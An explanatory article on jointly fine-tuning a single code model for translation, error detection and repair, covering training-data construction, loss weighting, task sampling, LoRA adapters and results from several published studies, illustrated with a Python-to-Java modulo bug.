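# Training one code model to translate, detect errors and repair: joint fine-tuning and transfer between the tasks

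## The three tasks and why one model might share them

A code model is a language model that has learned from large collections of source code and can write, explain or judge programs. Three of the tasks programmers give it are closely related. Translation means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it behaves the same. Error detection means judging whether code contains an error, and sometimes where. Repair means correcting faulty code. A developer can train a separate model for each task, or take one model and train it further on all three together, which is called joint fine-tuning. Developers hope that training on one task will also make the model better at the others, but it may make the model worse at them. A model that learns from its own output can also become more likely to repeat its errors.

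In everyday use, one model already does all three tasks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. Copies of one Anthropic model translated the files, reviewed the translations and fixed the problems that the reviewers and the compiler found. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, counts 19 known regressions, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. The port did not test joint fine-tuning, so it is not evidence that training on the tasks together helps. A very small function can show the kind of mistake that got through.

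### One function in two languages

The Python function below takes a timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and returns the hour of the day.

```python
def hour_of_day(t):
    s = t % 86400
    return s // 3600
```

Suppose a model translates it into Java and produces this draft, its first attempt:

```java
static long hourOfDay(long t) {
    long s = t % 86400;
    return s / 3600
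}
```

The syntax error is in line 3, which lacks its semicolon. The error of meaning is in line 2, which is legal Java and looks exactly like the Python. In Java, the result of `%` takes the sign of the number on the left, according to the Java specification as quoted by CERT, a publisher of secure-coding rules. In Python it takes the sign of the number on the right, according to the University of Vermont's *Modulo, floor division, and modular arithmetic*. The two versions agree for any date since 1970. At 23:00 on 31 December 1969, the timestamp is −3600, and Python returns 23 while the Java draft, once it compiles, returns −1. One second before 1970 the draft returns 0, which is arguably worse because 0 is a valid hour. Guido van Rossum, who designed Python, gave almost this calculation as a reason for Python's rule, in an explanation carried by PyCoder's Weekly.

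A Java compiler reports the missing semicolon and nothing else. After someone adds the semicolon the function compiles, and it goes on returning wrong hours for every moment before 1970 except exact midnights. Only a test with an early date will expose it. The correct version replaces line 2 with `long s = Math.floorMod(t, 86400);`, a library call that follows Python's rule. (Java's `/` also differs from Python's `//` on negative numbers, but with `s` never negative the difference cannot show.)

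Each task turns this material into an input and a target, the text that training teaches the model to produce.

| Task | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The Python function, with an instruction to write it in Java | The whole correct Java function |
| Error detection | The Java draft, sometimes with the Python original | "Faulty", sometimes with the line numbers 2 and 3 |
| Repair | The Java draft, sometimes with the Python original, the compiler's message or a failing test | The whole correct Java function, or only the changed lines |

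Syntax checking is a narrower form of error detection that counts only the syntax error on line 3. Repair is called self-repair when the model fixes a draft it wrote itself. Translation and repair can have exactly the same target output, here the correct Java function, and differ only in their input.

The table has "sometimes" because the draft alone is enough to identify some errors but not others. A missing semicolon is wrong in every Java program, but nobody can be sure from the draft alone that line 2 is wrong, since a program that only handles recent dates could use `%` and be correct. An error of meaning is a mismatch between the code and what somebody wanted from it, and the evidence of what they wanted is elsewhere, such as in the Python original, a test or a comment. A repairer that works on translated code has an advantage over one that works on ordinary code, because the original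 program is a complete record of the intended behaviour.

### Training, adapters and scores

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes how code models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model starts from random weights and learns to predict each next token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one) in a very large amount of unlabelled text and code. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the training on pairs of inputs and targets, such as the rows of the table above. A specialist is a copy of the pretrained model fine-tuned on only one task.

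Both stages usually minimise the same quantity, the next-token loss. For an input x and a target made of tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over every position t, of log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after seeing the input and the earlier part of the target. A correct token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training nudges the weights to bring the total down. The formula has no term for whether the program works. Every token counts alike, and a wrong `%` is one slip among thirty or forty tokens.

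Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers freeze the pretrained model and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights in compressed form, typically at four bits each. Developers can train a separate adapter for each of the three tasks on the same frozen model, but then nothing one adapter learns in fine-tuning reaches the others. If they train a single adapter on all three, the tasks share the same small set of weights, which can help or hurt performance.

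One of the two ways researchers score the results is to run the code against tests. Pass@1 is the share of problems for which a single attempt passes all the tests. If a model makes 20 attempts at a problem and 5 pass, its estimated pass@1 on that problem is 25%. The score is only as good as the tests. For example, the faulty `hourOfDay` would pass a suite with no dates before 1970 once its missing semicolon was added.

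The other way is to measure how closely the code resembles a reference solution, without running it. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed the best-known score of this kind for code. It is a weighted sum of four parts, with a weight of 0.25 each in their worked example:

- BLEU, a score borrowed from the translation of human languages, which counts short runs of tokens that the two texts share
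- a version of the token count in which keywords such as `return` weigh five times as much as other tokens
- the share of the reference's syntax tree that reappears in the candidate
- the share of its data flow that reappears, meaning which variable gets its value from which

Ren and colleagues added the last part, the data-flow comparison, because the other parts can miss a plain error. In their example, a function that returns `x` instead of `y` still gets a BLEU of 95.47 and a syntax-tree match of 100. Comparing data flow catches that mistake, but it would do little about `hourOfDay`, where `s` gets its value from `t` in both the faulty and the correct version. CodeBLEU can also mark down correct code. In another of their examples, a correct function loses more than ten points because one variable has a different name. CodeBLEU did follow programmers' ratings more closely than BLEU on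 Java-to-C# translation and on Java repair, so it is of some use for comparing systems. But it is much weaker evidence than pass@1 that code works, and a gain in CodeBLEU alone should carry little weight.

Transfer from repair to translation is the translation score of a model fine-tuned on both tasks minus that of a specialist fine-tuned on translation alone. A negative difference is called negative transfer. To use invented numbers, if the specialist solves 40 of 100 test problems and the joint model solves 43, transfer is plus 3 points, which could easily be luck on so small a test. Both runs have to start from the same pretrained model and use the same translation examples, but even then the comparison is not quite clean. If the joint model sees all the translation data plus the repair data, it trains for longer than the specialist. If the experimenter fixes the total amount of training,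 the joint model trains less on translation. Both choices are valid, but the first tests whether adding repair training helps translation, and the second tests whether it helps to replace some translation training with repair training.

### Why skill might carry over

All three tasks draw on the same knowledge. A model that has learned how Java's `%` treats negative numbers can avoid the error when it translates, detect it in a draft, and correct it. Translation into Java and repair of Java must both follow Java's grammar, and a syntax checker applies the same rules. Translating a Python function also requires working out what it computes, as does checking whether the Java version computes the same thing.

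Sharing a model could also help with the shortage of translation data. Translation needs pairs of programs that do the same thing in two languages, and such pairs are rare. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) reviewed 57 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation* and list this scarcity among the main difficulties of the field. Repair examples are easier to find, because every bug fix in a project's history leaves a version of the code from before and after the change. Ren and colleagues used datasets of 11,800 pairs of Java and C# methods for translation and more than 120,000 pairs of buggy and fixed Java functions for repair. If a model learns anything general about Java from the repair pairs, that could help it translate into Java.

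It is not clear how much a pretrained model can still learn from the three tasks. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* puts The Stack v2, a widely used pretraining collection, at roughly 900 billion tokens of code in over 600 languages. A model trained on a good part of that can already place semicolons correctly in Java, so fine-tuning on repair can hardly improve its grammar much. Transfer seems more likely to help with what models learn poorly in pretraining, such as where two languages look alike but behave differently, or how to check a line against what it was supposed to do.

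### Why it might not

The most obvious obstacle to sharing one model is that the tasks' outputs differ in form. Error detection may require a single word, and translation a whole function. A model can become good at producing the right word without getting better at writing code, and the two kinds of target contribute very different amounts to the loss.

An early attempt to treat repair as translation revealed a deeper difference between the two tasks. In the years up to 2020, several groups built repair tools by training translation models to turn faulty code into fixed code, as if the two were different languages. Ding, Devanbu and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Patching as Translation* on about 60,000 one-line Java fixes from GitHub, using a Transformer (the standard design of language models) trained only on those fixes.

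Their main objection is that the faulty code often lacks the information needed for the fix. A French sentence contains nearly everything that its English translation has to express, but 89.5% of the fixes used at least one token that was absent from the buggy line, and for 49.5% of them the token was absent from the rest of the file too. Similar bugs were also little help. The line `LOG.error(e);` turned up repeatedly in their data, and one developer fixed it by lowering the error to a warning while another added a message about unreadable settings. A model could not tell from the line alone which fix to choose.

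Ding and colleagues also found that a translation model learns mainly to reproduce unchanged code rather than to find the edit. Just over half of the fixes changed a single token, so a model can predict most of a fix by copying the bug. After ten passes through the training data, their model predicted about 83% of the tokens correctly but only 4.5% of the complete lines. The buggy lines already had an average BLEU of 0.61 against their own fixes, while good systems for human languages reached around 0.4 at the time, so a high BLEU score is poor evidence that a bug has been fixed. When the model output only the edit and its position, the share of bugs it fixed at the first try rose from 3.30% to 4.31%. Giving the original model 500 tokens of surrounding code, which should have supplied some of the missing information, lowered its share to 1.83%.

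These results cover one-line Java bugs and a small model with no pretraining. The part of the objection about missing vocabulary is weaker for present-day code models. The name `floorMod` appears in neither the faulty `hourOfDay` nor its Python original, but it will have appeared many times in such a model's pretraining data, so the model does not need to find it in the input. Pretraining cannot supply the missing intention, however, because no amount of other people's Java shows whether this program has to handle dates before 1970.

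The part of the objection that still stands matters for joint training, because a translator must preserve what its input does, while a repairer must change it. Given a Python function with a bug, a faithful translator writes Java with the same bug, which is correct for translation but would be a failure for repair. One model trained on both tasks has to learn when to preserve the code's behavior and when to change it, perhaps with only a line of instruction to indicate which is wanted. The Bun port shows how easily a model can preserve bugs when the aim is fidelity. One of the faults Sumner lists is an off-by-one error that was already in the Zig code. The model copied it into Rust, and it surfaced only because a separate porting mistake had made the faulty line reachable.

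## Building the joint training set and loss

A joint training run needs many examples of translation, error detection and repair, each with an input and a target. Very little code comes in that form, so developers have to build the examples from code that people wrote for other reasons. The model's behavior depends a good deal on how they build them.

### Translation pairs and detection labels

Translation needs matched programs, known as parallel code. One source is ported software, such as a Java library with a C# version. Programming contests are a much larger source. For *xCodeEval*, Khan, Bari and colleagues (2023) collected 25 million submissions to 7,514 problems on the contest site Codeforces. A Python solution and a Java solution that both pass a problem's tests can serve as a translation pair, but if the two programmers chose quite different algorithms, the pair is a poor example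 of faithful translation.

Detection labels for syntax errors take almost no effort to produce, because a parser or compiler can assign them automatically. In *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) ran Python's parser over about 3 million short snippets from GitHub and found 38,000 with syntax errors. Khan and colleagues used the contest site's metadata to label nearly 20 million training programs as compiling or not compiling.

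Detecting errors of meaning requires running tests. The contest problems average about 50 tests each, and a program counts as faulty if it fails any of them. The model learns whatever the check enforces, so a compiler's labels would teach it that the faulty `%` in `hourOfDay` is correct.

### Broken code and its repair

The easiest way to get repair pairs is to damage correct code and use the original as the target. Yasunaga and Liang made eight damaged versions of each of 2.6 million Python snippets by randomly dropping, inserting or replacing one to three tokens, then trained a small Transformer (the "fixer") to undo the damage. The fixer repaired 62.0% of 15,000 held-out real faulty snippets. Training it for longer on random damage barely helped.

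People's mistakes follow patterns, unlike random corruptions. For example, people forget a closing parenthesis mostly inside other parentheses. To imitate a typical indentation error, the corrupting program has to add or remove a matching pair of tokens, which almost never happens by chance. The fixer repaired only 39.4% of real indentation errors.

Bug fixes in a project's history provide training pairs that contain real mistakes, but bugs of any one kind are scarce. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, searched the histories of Python projects for functions in which the programmer had used the wrong variable. They found 1,309 across 678 repositories, which is far too few to train a model without other data.

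Break-It-Fix-It was an early and influential way around this shortage. It trains a second model, the "breaker", to make realistic errors, and repeats four steps:

1. The fixer attempts the real faulty snippets, and the parser decides which attempts to keep.
2. The breaker trains on those pairs in reverse, from correct code to faulty code.
3. The breaker damages correct snippets, and the parser discards any output that is still valid.
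4. The fixer trains on the pairs from steps 1 and 3.

After two rounds, the fixer repaired 90.5% of the held-out snippets. Most of the gain came from the real errors, since a version without the breaker still reached 88.6%. The breaker mattered more when real errors were scarce. With a tenth of them, accuracy was 86.7% with the breaker and 78.5% without it. Removing the parser's checks from the full method lowered accuracy to 84.0%. All these figures are for syntax errors in short Python snippets. A repair counted as successful if the result parsed and differed from the input by fewer than five tokens, whether or not the program did what its author wanted.

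A more recent dataset shows how hard it is to make realistic errors on purpose. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,125 faulty proofs from 39,492 correct ones in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A Lean proof that compiles does prove the stated theorem, so the compiler catches errors of meaning that a Java compiler would miss. They made most of the faulty proofs by swapping a theorem that the proof relies on for a similar one, or a proof command for a related one. For the rest, they deleted a line, or everything after some line, asked a language model to fill the gap correctly, and kept the attempts that failed to compile.

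They also tried and dropped several other methods:

- When they asked a model to introduce an "interesting" error, it made the same few superficial changes over and over.
- When they named a well-known Lean pitfall for it to imitate, it often ignored the pitfall, rewrote five to ten lines or altered the theorem itself.
- Translating a whole proof into English or into Rocq, another proof language, and back again gave a proof too unlike the original to count as a faulty version of it. After a round trip through Lean 3, an older version of the language, the proof often still compiled.
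- When they cut a block out of the middle of a proof, the model filled the gap without regard to the lines that followed.
- When they passed one proving model's failed proofs to a stronger model for repair, it usually wrote a new proof from scratch.

A repair pair is useful only if the first version is really broken and the second is close to it, and most of these methods failed to meet one of those conditions. Small controlled substitutions worked, as did genuine attempts that failed. Wang and colleagues rejected the other methods after looking at their output and report no training runs on them, so this is more a practical judgement than a measured result. Training on the finished dataset raised the share of proofs that a general model with 4 billion weights could repair from 1.1% to 27.4%. However, the test errors came from the same four methods as the training errors, so the result may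 not carry over to mistakes that people make.

Training pairs can also come from the unfinished drafts of a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole program over many steps. Towards the end, its drafts look like code with a small flaw. In one example from *Diffusion is a code repair operator and generator* (Singh, Verbruggen and colleagues, 2025), a late draft of an Excel formula lacks a table name, which the model adds a few steps later. Singh and colleagues paired such drafts with the final programs and fine-tuned three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs.

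On real PowerShell errors, the best of these models repaired 34.2%, against 29.4% for the best model trained on errors from GPT-4.1. On Python, the 2B model repaired 91.1%, against 87.3% when trained on errors from Break-It-Fix-It, but the 7B model repaired 89.3% with either. The Python test had only 200 snippets, so the 2B model's lead is only a few snippets. The method handles only syntax errors, in programs of up to 128 tokens. It also accepts any draft that differs from the final program, without using a parser to check that the draft is broken and the final program is sound.

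### Correct code among the faulty

The training set needs correct programs for both detection and repair. If every program in the detection examples is faulty, the model can score perfectly by always answering "faulty". Similarly, if the repair examples contain only faulty programs, none of them train the model to leave a correct program unchanged. The target output for a correct program is "correct" in detection and the same program in repair.

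The right share of correct code is harder to determine. He et al. fine-tuned CuBERT, a small model pretrained on Python, to detect wrong variables, using equal numbers of correct functions and artificially damaged ones. The model was close to perfect on a test built the same way, but it missed far more when the bugs were real. When the test also included correct functions in realistic numbers, the model's precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was only 3%.

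The rarity of bugs accounts for much of that collapse. Suppose a detector finds every bug and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct functions. On a balanced test, its precision is 99%. He et al. cite a ratio of about one faulty program to 2,000 correct ones in practice. At that ratio, the same detector raises 20 false alarms for every real bug, so its precision is about 5%.

To fix this, they trained the detector in two phases, first on the balanced artificial data and then on real bugs in roughly their natural proportion, with 626 faulty functions to 118,888 correct ones. Detectors trained with only one phase, or with the two mixed together, performed worse. A joint model that will mostly check its own drafts probably needs a larger share of faulty code, since a model's drafts are wrong much more often than code in an established repository.

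*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) both report that, even before any fine-tuning, models reject more correct code when the prompt asks them to explain and fix it as well as judge it. Correct examples in the repair set should counteract this tendency. Yasunaga and Liang did not need them because their fixer received only code that the parser had already rejected.

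### Prompts and held-out problems

Every example also needs a task label, usually a fixed instruction at the start of the prompt. The same Python function and Java draft can appear in both a detection example and a repair example, in which case the instruction is the only difference between the two inputs. In *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks*, Haque, Afrin and Mastropaolo (2026) trained models on translation, code generation and summarization (describing code in a sentence), with a separate instruction for each task. They gave each single-task model the same instruction that the joint model received for that task, so the wording could not explain any difference between the models' results.

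A repair prompt can contain much more. The one in the Lean dataset includes the faulty proof, the line where it failed, the compiler's message and what remained to be proved at that point. The loss is usually computed only on the target, so a longer prompt gives the model more evidence without adding text it must learn to reproduce.

When developers set test data aside before training, it is safer to hold out whole problems than single examples. Khan and colleagues reserved 1,354 contest problems, and Wang and colleagues kept all the faulty versions of a proof on the same side of the train-test split. Joint training makes this precaution more important. For example, the correct `hourOfDay` is the target of both a translation example and a repair example. If the repair example is in the training set and the translation example is in the test set, the joint model will have trained on the answer,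 unlike the translation specialist. The advantage this gives the joint model would look like transfer between the tasks.

### Adding up the losses

The joint loss is a weighted sum over the tasks:

joint loss = w₁ × translation loss + w₂ × detection loss + w₃ × repair loss

Each term in the joint loss is the next-token loss on one task's examples, and the developer chooses the weights. One option is to add the losses without weights, as He and colleagues did for detecting, locating and repairing a bug. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Fine-Tuning for Enhanced Program Repair with LLMs*, used Loss₁ + λ × Loss₂, where Loss₁ is for the corrected code alone and Loss₂ is for the corrected code with an explanation. As they write it, each loss is a sum over tokens, so the longer target counts for more even when λ is 1.

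Many training runs have no explicit task weights. The developer pools the examples and averages the loss over all target tokens, so tasks with longer targets unintentionally get more weight. For example, if a batch contains a 200-token translation, a 200-token repaired function and a one-token detection answer, detection accounts for only one of the 401 tokens in the average.

| | Translation | Repair | Detection |
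|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the target | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Weight if the loss averages over tokens | 200/401 (49.9%) | 200/401 (49.9%) | 1/401 (0.25%) |
| Weight if it averages over items | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With token averaging, the model could fail at detection with almost no increase in the total loss. The imbalance is a little less severe in practice, because most tokens in a function are easy to predict and add little to the loss. If the code tokens average a loss of 0.05 and the model is guessing on detection (a loss of 0.69), detection makes up about 3% of the total instead of 0.25%. With item averaging, the one detection token weighs as much as 200 tokens of translation, so a wrong label does much more damage.

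Adding other text to the target can also make the model worse at repair. In the Lean experiments, the 4B model repaired 31.2% of proofs when it trained on corrected proofs alone and 27.4% when each target also contained an explanation and a suggested fix. One possible reason is that the explanation takes up part of the loss. Another is that the explanation comes before the proof, so a wrong explanation can cause errors in the proof.

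In *MFTCoder*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to balance these losses for code models. Their basic loss averages over all the target tokens within each task and then over the tasks, so each of three tasks gets a third of the weight regardless of how many examples it has or how short its answers are. They also considered weights based on the number of examples, but warned that these may work badly for tasks with yes-or-no answers.

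They offered two further adjustments. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples the model already handles well by multiplying each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, the value He and colleagues used in their bug detector, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one at p = 0.5 keeps 25%. The other adjustment tracks the loss on held-out examples of each task and gives more weight to the task improving most slowly.

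Their main experiment tested only averaging by task. They fine-tuned a 13B CodeLlama model on five tasks, which included translation but neither detection nor repair, and compared it with a model trained on the same data pooled together. Average pass@1 on translation rose from 73.29% to 74.22%, although it rose in only three language directions and fell in the other three. On writing Python from a description, pass@1 rose from 53.6% to 56.0%. The gains are small, but none of the five tasks had one-word answers, and balancing should matter most when some tasks do.

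### How often each task appears

The developer has to choose how often to draw examples from each task, as well as the loss weights applied to those examples. Proportional sampling draws every example equally often, so a large task dominates, while balanced sampling draws equally often from every task. Temperature sampling gives a task with n examples a share proportional to n^(1/T), where T is the temperature. It is the same as proportional sampling at T = 1 and approaches balanced sampling as T grows.

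Haque and colleagues had 416,743 examples of summarization, 416,741 of code generation and only 20,600 of translation. They used proportional sampling and trained a balanced 3B model for comparison. The table shows how each scheme would sample their data over 854,084 draws, the number of examples in the whole set.

| Sampling | Share of each large task | Share of translation | Average appearances of each translation example |
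|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (T = 1) | 48.8% | 2.4% | 1 |
| Temperature, T = 2 | 45.0% | 10.0% | 4.1 |
| Temperature, T = 5 | 39.2% | 21.5% | 8.9 |
| Balanced | 33.3% | 33.3% | 13.8 |

The last column shows the drawback of balancing, which is repetition. A model trained on the same translation 14 times in one pass, and again in later passes, may start to memorise it.

A developer could instead keep proportional sampling and multiply the translation loss by 13.8. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods are equivalent if every update uses the whole dataset. With the small batches used in real training, weighting the loss gives noisier updates than changing the sampling. About 46% of batches of 32 examples would contain no translation examples, and any that appeared in the other batches would have their gradients multiplied by 13.8.

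Li and colleagues compared sampling the smaller language more often with weighting its loss more heavily, using 40 million English-French translation pairs and 600,000 English-Romanian ones. Sampling Romanian more often made training faster, but at high sampling temperatures the model overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French. They got better results by starting at a temperature of 5 and dropping to 1 halfway through. In a test with eight languages, this schedule raised BLEU on the smallest ones by 3.1 points over proportional sampling and lowered it on the largest by 0.2. It seems worth trying on code, where translation often has less data than the other tasks.

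Sampling cannot make up for a badly averaged loss. The training set of Khan and colleagues has 19.9 million examples for compile-or-not detection, 5.5 million for translation and 4.7 million for repair, so proportional sampling would draw 66% of examples from detection. But if the targets have the lengths in the earlier example, detection would still supply less than 1% of the target tokens, so it would barely affect a loss averaged over all of them. A developer who looked only at the number of examples would wrongly think that detection dominated the run.

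### One adapter or one for each task

After choosing the data and the loss, the developer has to decide which weights to train. Haque and colleagues used QLoRA on Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained one shared adapter on all three of their tasks and a separate adapter for each. Every adapter was the same size, with matrices of rank 8 (the length of their shorter dimension). The shared adapter therefore had the same number of trainable parameters for three tasks as each separate adapter had for one.

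Training a shared adapter also has to stop at the same point for every task. Haque and colleagues stopped training each specialist when its own score stopped improving, but stopped the joint model according to an average over the tasks. By then, the joint model may have started to overfit on a small task such as translation, or may still be improving on it. Separate adapters avoid this problem, but the software has to switch between them whenever a job moves from translating to checking or repairing.

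Another option is to train the specialists separately and merge their weights into one model. Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Code LLMs*, compared merging with joint training on Python code generation and summarization. With a 1.5B Qwen model, joint training came within 1.3% of the specialists on average, while the best merged model lost about 7%. With the 7B version, merging was slightly better, losing 2.1% compared with 2.6% for joint training. They suggest that fine-tuning changed largely the same weights for both tasks in the smaller models, so the changes interfered when merged, while the changes in the larger models overlapped less.

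## One shared model compared with separate models

Haque and colleagues compared one shared adapter with three specialized ones on translation, code generation and summarization, but not on error detection or repair. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder at four sizes, and also CodeLlama-7B to see whether the results held for another family of models.

### Translation between Java and C#

The translation test had 1,000 methods in each direction and no test suites, so the scores are CodeBLEU.

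| Model | Java to C#, specialist | Java to C#, joint | C# to Java, specialist | C# to Java, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 75.77 | 68.92 | 75.36 | 68.37 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 72.27 | 73.08 | 69.35 | 70.72 |
| Qwen 3B | 66.83 | 62.88 | 72.81 | 71.22 |
| Qwen 7B | 77.70 | 55.37 | 71.26 | 49.83 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 82.22 | 79.45 | 82.48 | 79.98 |

The joint model did worse in eight of the ten comparisons. Haque and colleagues report significance tests for CodeLlama and the three smaller Qwen models, but not for the 7B Qwen model. For the three smaller Qwen models, the differences from Java to C# were all statistically significant, including at 1.5B, where the joint model did better. From C# to Java, only the 0.5B difference was significant. None of the CodeLlama differences was significant.

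These tests compare two finished models on the same items, so they cannot show how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training. Haque and colleagues trained each configuration once. The specialists' scores suggest that the variation is large. From Java to C#, the specialist scores 75.77 at 0.5B, 66.83 at 3B and 77.70 at 7B. A larger model of the same family should not be nine points worse at translation, so a gap of a few points between a specialist and a joint model is weak evidence of transfer in either direction.

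The gaps at 7B are over 21 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The joint 7B model even scored below the joint 0.5B model. Much of the joint 7B model's output was probably malformed or cut short. A code analyser could parse 88.1% of its C# functions, compared with 99.7% of the specialist's, and its translations were 17% shorter in total.

In their abstract, Haque and colleagues describe joint training as "competitive or superior" at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, compared with both the specialists and joint training of all the weights. This is plainly wrong for translation at 7B, where the joint model is the worst choice in the table, and they call the result a clear limitation in the body of the paper. A reader who saw only the abstract might choose that model for translation.

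They suggest that the adapter may have been too small. They kept the rank at 8 for every model, so the adapter's share of the weights fell from 0.60% at 1.5B to 0.27% at 7B. The 7B model scored 72.10 and 70.54 in the two directions when they trained all its weights on the three tasks together, which supports this explanation because it shows that a model of that size can learn them jointly. But the adapter's absolute size more than doubled between 1.5B and 7B, and CodeLlama-7B lost less than three points with an adapter of the same rank, so the cause remains unknown.

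### Writing code and summaries

For code generation there were test suites, so the scores are pass@1, on 190 Python problems and 184 Java problems.

| Model | Python, specialist | Python, joint | Java, specialist | Java, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 15.79% | 15.79% | 21.74% | 20.11% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.84% | 18.95% | 25.54% | 19.02% |
| Qwen 3B | 20.53% | 21.05% | 29.89% | 32.07% |
| Qwen 7B | 22.63% | 20.53% | 30.43% | 33.70% |
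| CodeLlama 7B | 21.58% | 21.58% | 33.15% | 25.00% |

Haque and colleagues conclude that the benefits of joint training generally grow with model size, but their evidence is thin. The 3B joint model solved only one more Python problem and four more Java problems than the specialist. At 7B, Qwen gained on Java and lost on Python, while CodeLlama lost on Java. None of the differences they tested was significant, not even the 1.5B model's loss on Java, where the joint model solved 35 problems and the specialist 47. The safest reading is that joint training had no effect on code generation large enough for a test of this size to detect.

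Python summarization looks like the clearest success. The joint model had a higher BLEU than the specialist at every size, with 30.80 against 16.49 at 7B. Java summaries showed no such pattern. However, a summary can apparently come much closer to the reference wording, which BLEU measures, without conveying more about the code. At 0.5B, the joint adapter's BLEU was twice that of a joint model with all its weights trained (19.43 against 9.53). But when GPT-5 Mini rated how much of the code's content the summaries covered, on a scale of 1 to 5, the averages were 1.82 and 1.81. CodeBLEU is also a similarity score, so small CodeBLEU gains may not mean better translations either.

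### Cutting the larger tasks down

Translation supplied only 2.4% of the joint training examples, so the imbalance, rather than any conflict between the tasks, might have lowered its performance. To check, Haque and colleagues retrained the 3B joint model with equal numbers of examples from each task.

With the balanced model, CodeBLEU for translation from Java to C# rose from 62.88 to 66.12, close to the specialist model's 66.83. For C# to Java, it fell from 71.22 to 65.56, well below the specialist's 72.81. The average over the two directions fell slightly.

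Haque and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the results differ between Java and C#. Java is an output language in both the generation and translation data, whereas C# appears only in the translation data. Balancing the tasks removed most of the examples that trained the model to write Java, which may have hurt the model more than the smaller share of competing examples helped it. They present this as an observation and did not test it.

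They balanced the tasks by cutting the larger datasets to the size of the translation set, about 20,000 examples each. This shrank the whole training set by more than 90% but left the number of translation examples per pass unchanged. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing most of the other tasks' data, rather than the effect of training more on translation.

Cutting about 95% of the generation and summarization data did surprisingly little harm to those tasks. The balanced model solved 42 Python problems instead of 40 and 57 Java problems instead of 59, and its BLEU on Python summaries rose from 29.90 to 35.43. The removed data seems to have added nothing measurable, so a developer with a small translation set could probably discard much of the data for the larger tasks. However, the drop in C#-to-Java translation is a reason to keep plenty of code in the target language.

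### Training on two tasks at a time

Haque and colleagues also trained the 3B model on each pair of tasks. The table gives CodeBLEU for translation and pass@1 for generation.

| Training tasks | Java to C# | C# to Java | Writing Java | Writing Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task (specialist) | 66.83 | 72.81 | 29.89% | 20.53% |
| Translation and generation | 73.71 | 72.48 | 36.41% | 21.05% |
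| Translation and summarization | 5.35 | 7.35 | – | – |
| Generation and summarization | – | – | 34.23% | 19.47% |
| All three | 62.88 | 71.22 | 32.07% | 21.05% |

Translation and generation made the best pair. The model trained on both beat the translation specialist by almost seven points from Java to C#, and the generation specialist by 12 Java problems out of 184. This is the study's best evidence that two code-writing tasks can help each other, but it comes from one training run at one model size. An equally large difference, the 1.5B model's loss of 12 Java problems, was not significant.

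The model trained jointly on translation and summarization scored below 8 CodeBLEU in both translation directions, and the analyser could parse only about a fifth of its output. Haque and colleagues conclude that a joint model needs generation data to translate at all. That cannot be right as a general rule, because the model trained only on translation had no generation data either and scored 66.83.

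A likelier explanation is that the model was trained on too much summarization relative to translation. Both tasks give the model code as input, and in this mixture about 95% of the examples had a one-sentence summary as the target. The model may have learned to respond to code with a short piece of text, regardless of the instruction. Its output was short, at 845 lines of C# compared with 5,890 from the three-task model. Adding generation would counteract this tendency, since just over half of the targets would then be code. A milder form of the same confusion could also explain the 7B model's short, malformed translations. Reading a sample of the failed outputs would largely settle the question.

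If this explanation is correct, it matters for combining translation with error detection, because detection also takes code as input and has a very short target. Detection labels are easy to produce, so they can outnumber translations. A developer should therefore check early in training that the joint model still produces whole programs when asked to translate.

### One adapter for several kinds of judgement

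One way to prevent such confusion is to give each task its own small output layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Model, Many Skills* for four tasks in which the model judges code instead of writing it. The tasks shared one adapter. They used four models of about 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters and compared several kinds of adapter, including LoRA. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with LoRA.

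| Task | Specialist | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection: do two Java methods do the same thing? (F1) | 93.99 | 92.47 |
| Vulnerability detection: does a C function contain a security flaw? (accuracy) | 62.85 | 57.39 |
| Flaky tests: will a Java test pass on some runs and fail on others? (F1) | 69.82 | 70.97 |
| Code search: which function matches a description? (MRR) | 39.81 | 31.43 |

F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases found. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is higher when the correct function appears nearer the top of the search results.

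Akli and colleagues put the average performance loss from joint training at 1% to 3% and call it acceptable. That average includes a drop of 7 to 11 points on code search, depending on the type of adapter. On another model, CodeT5+, joint training with LoRA cut the search score from 37.70 to 22.21.

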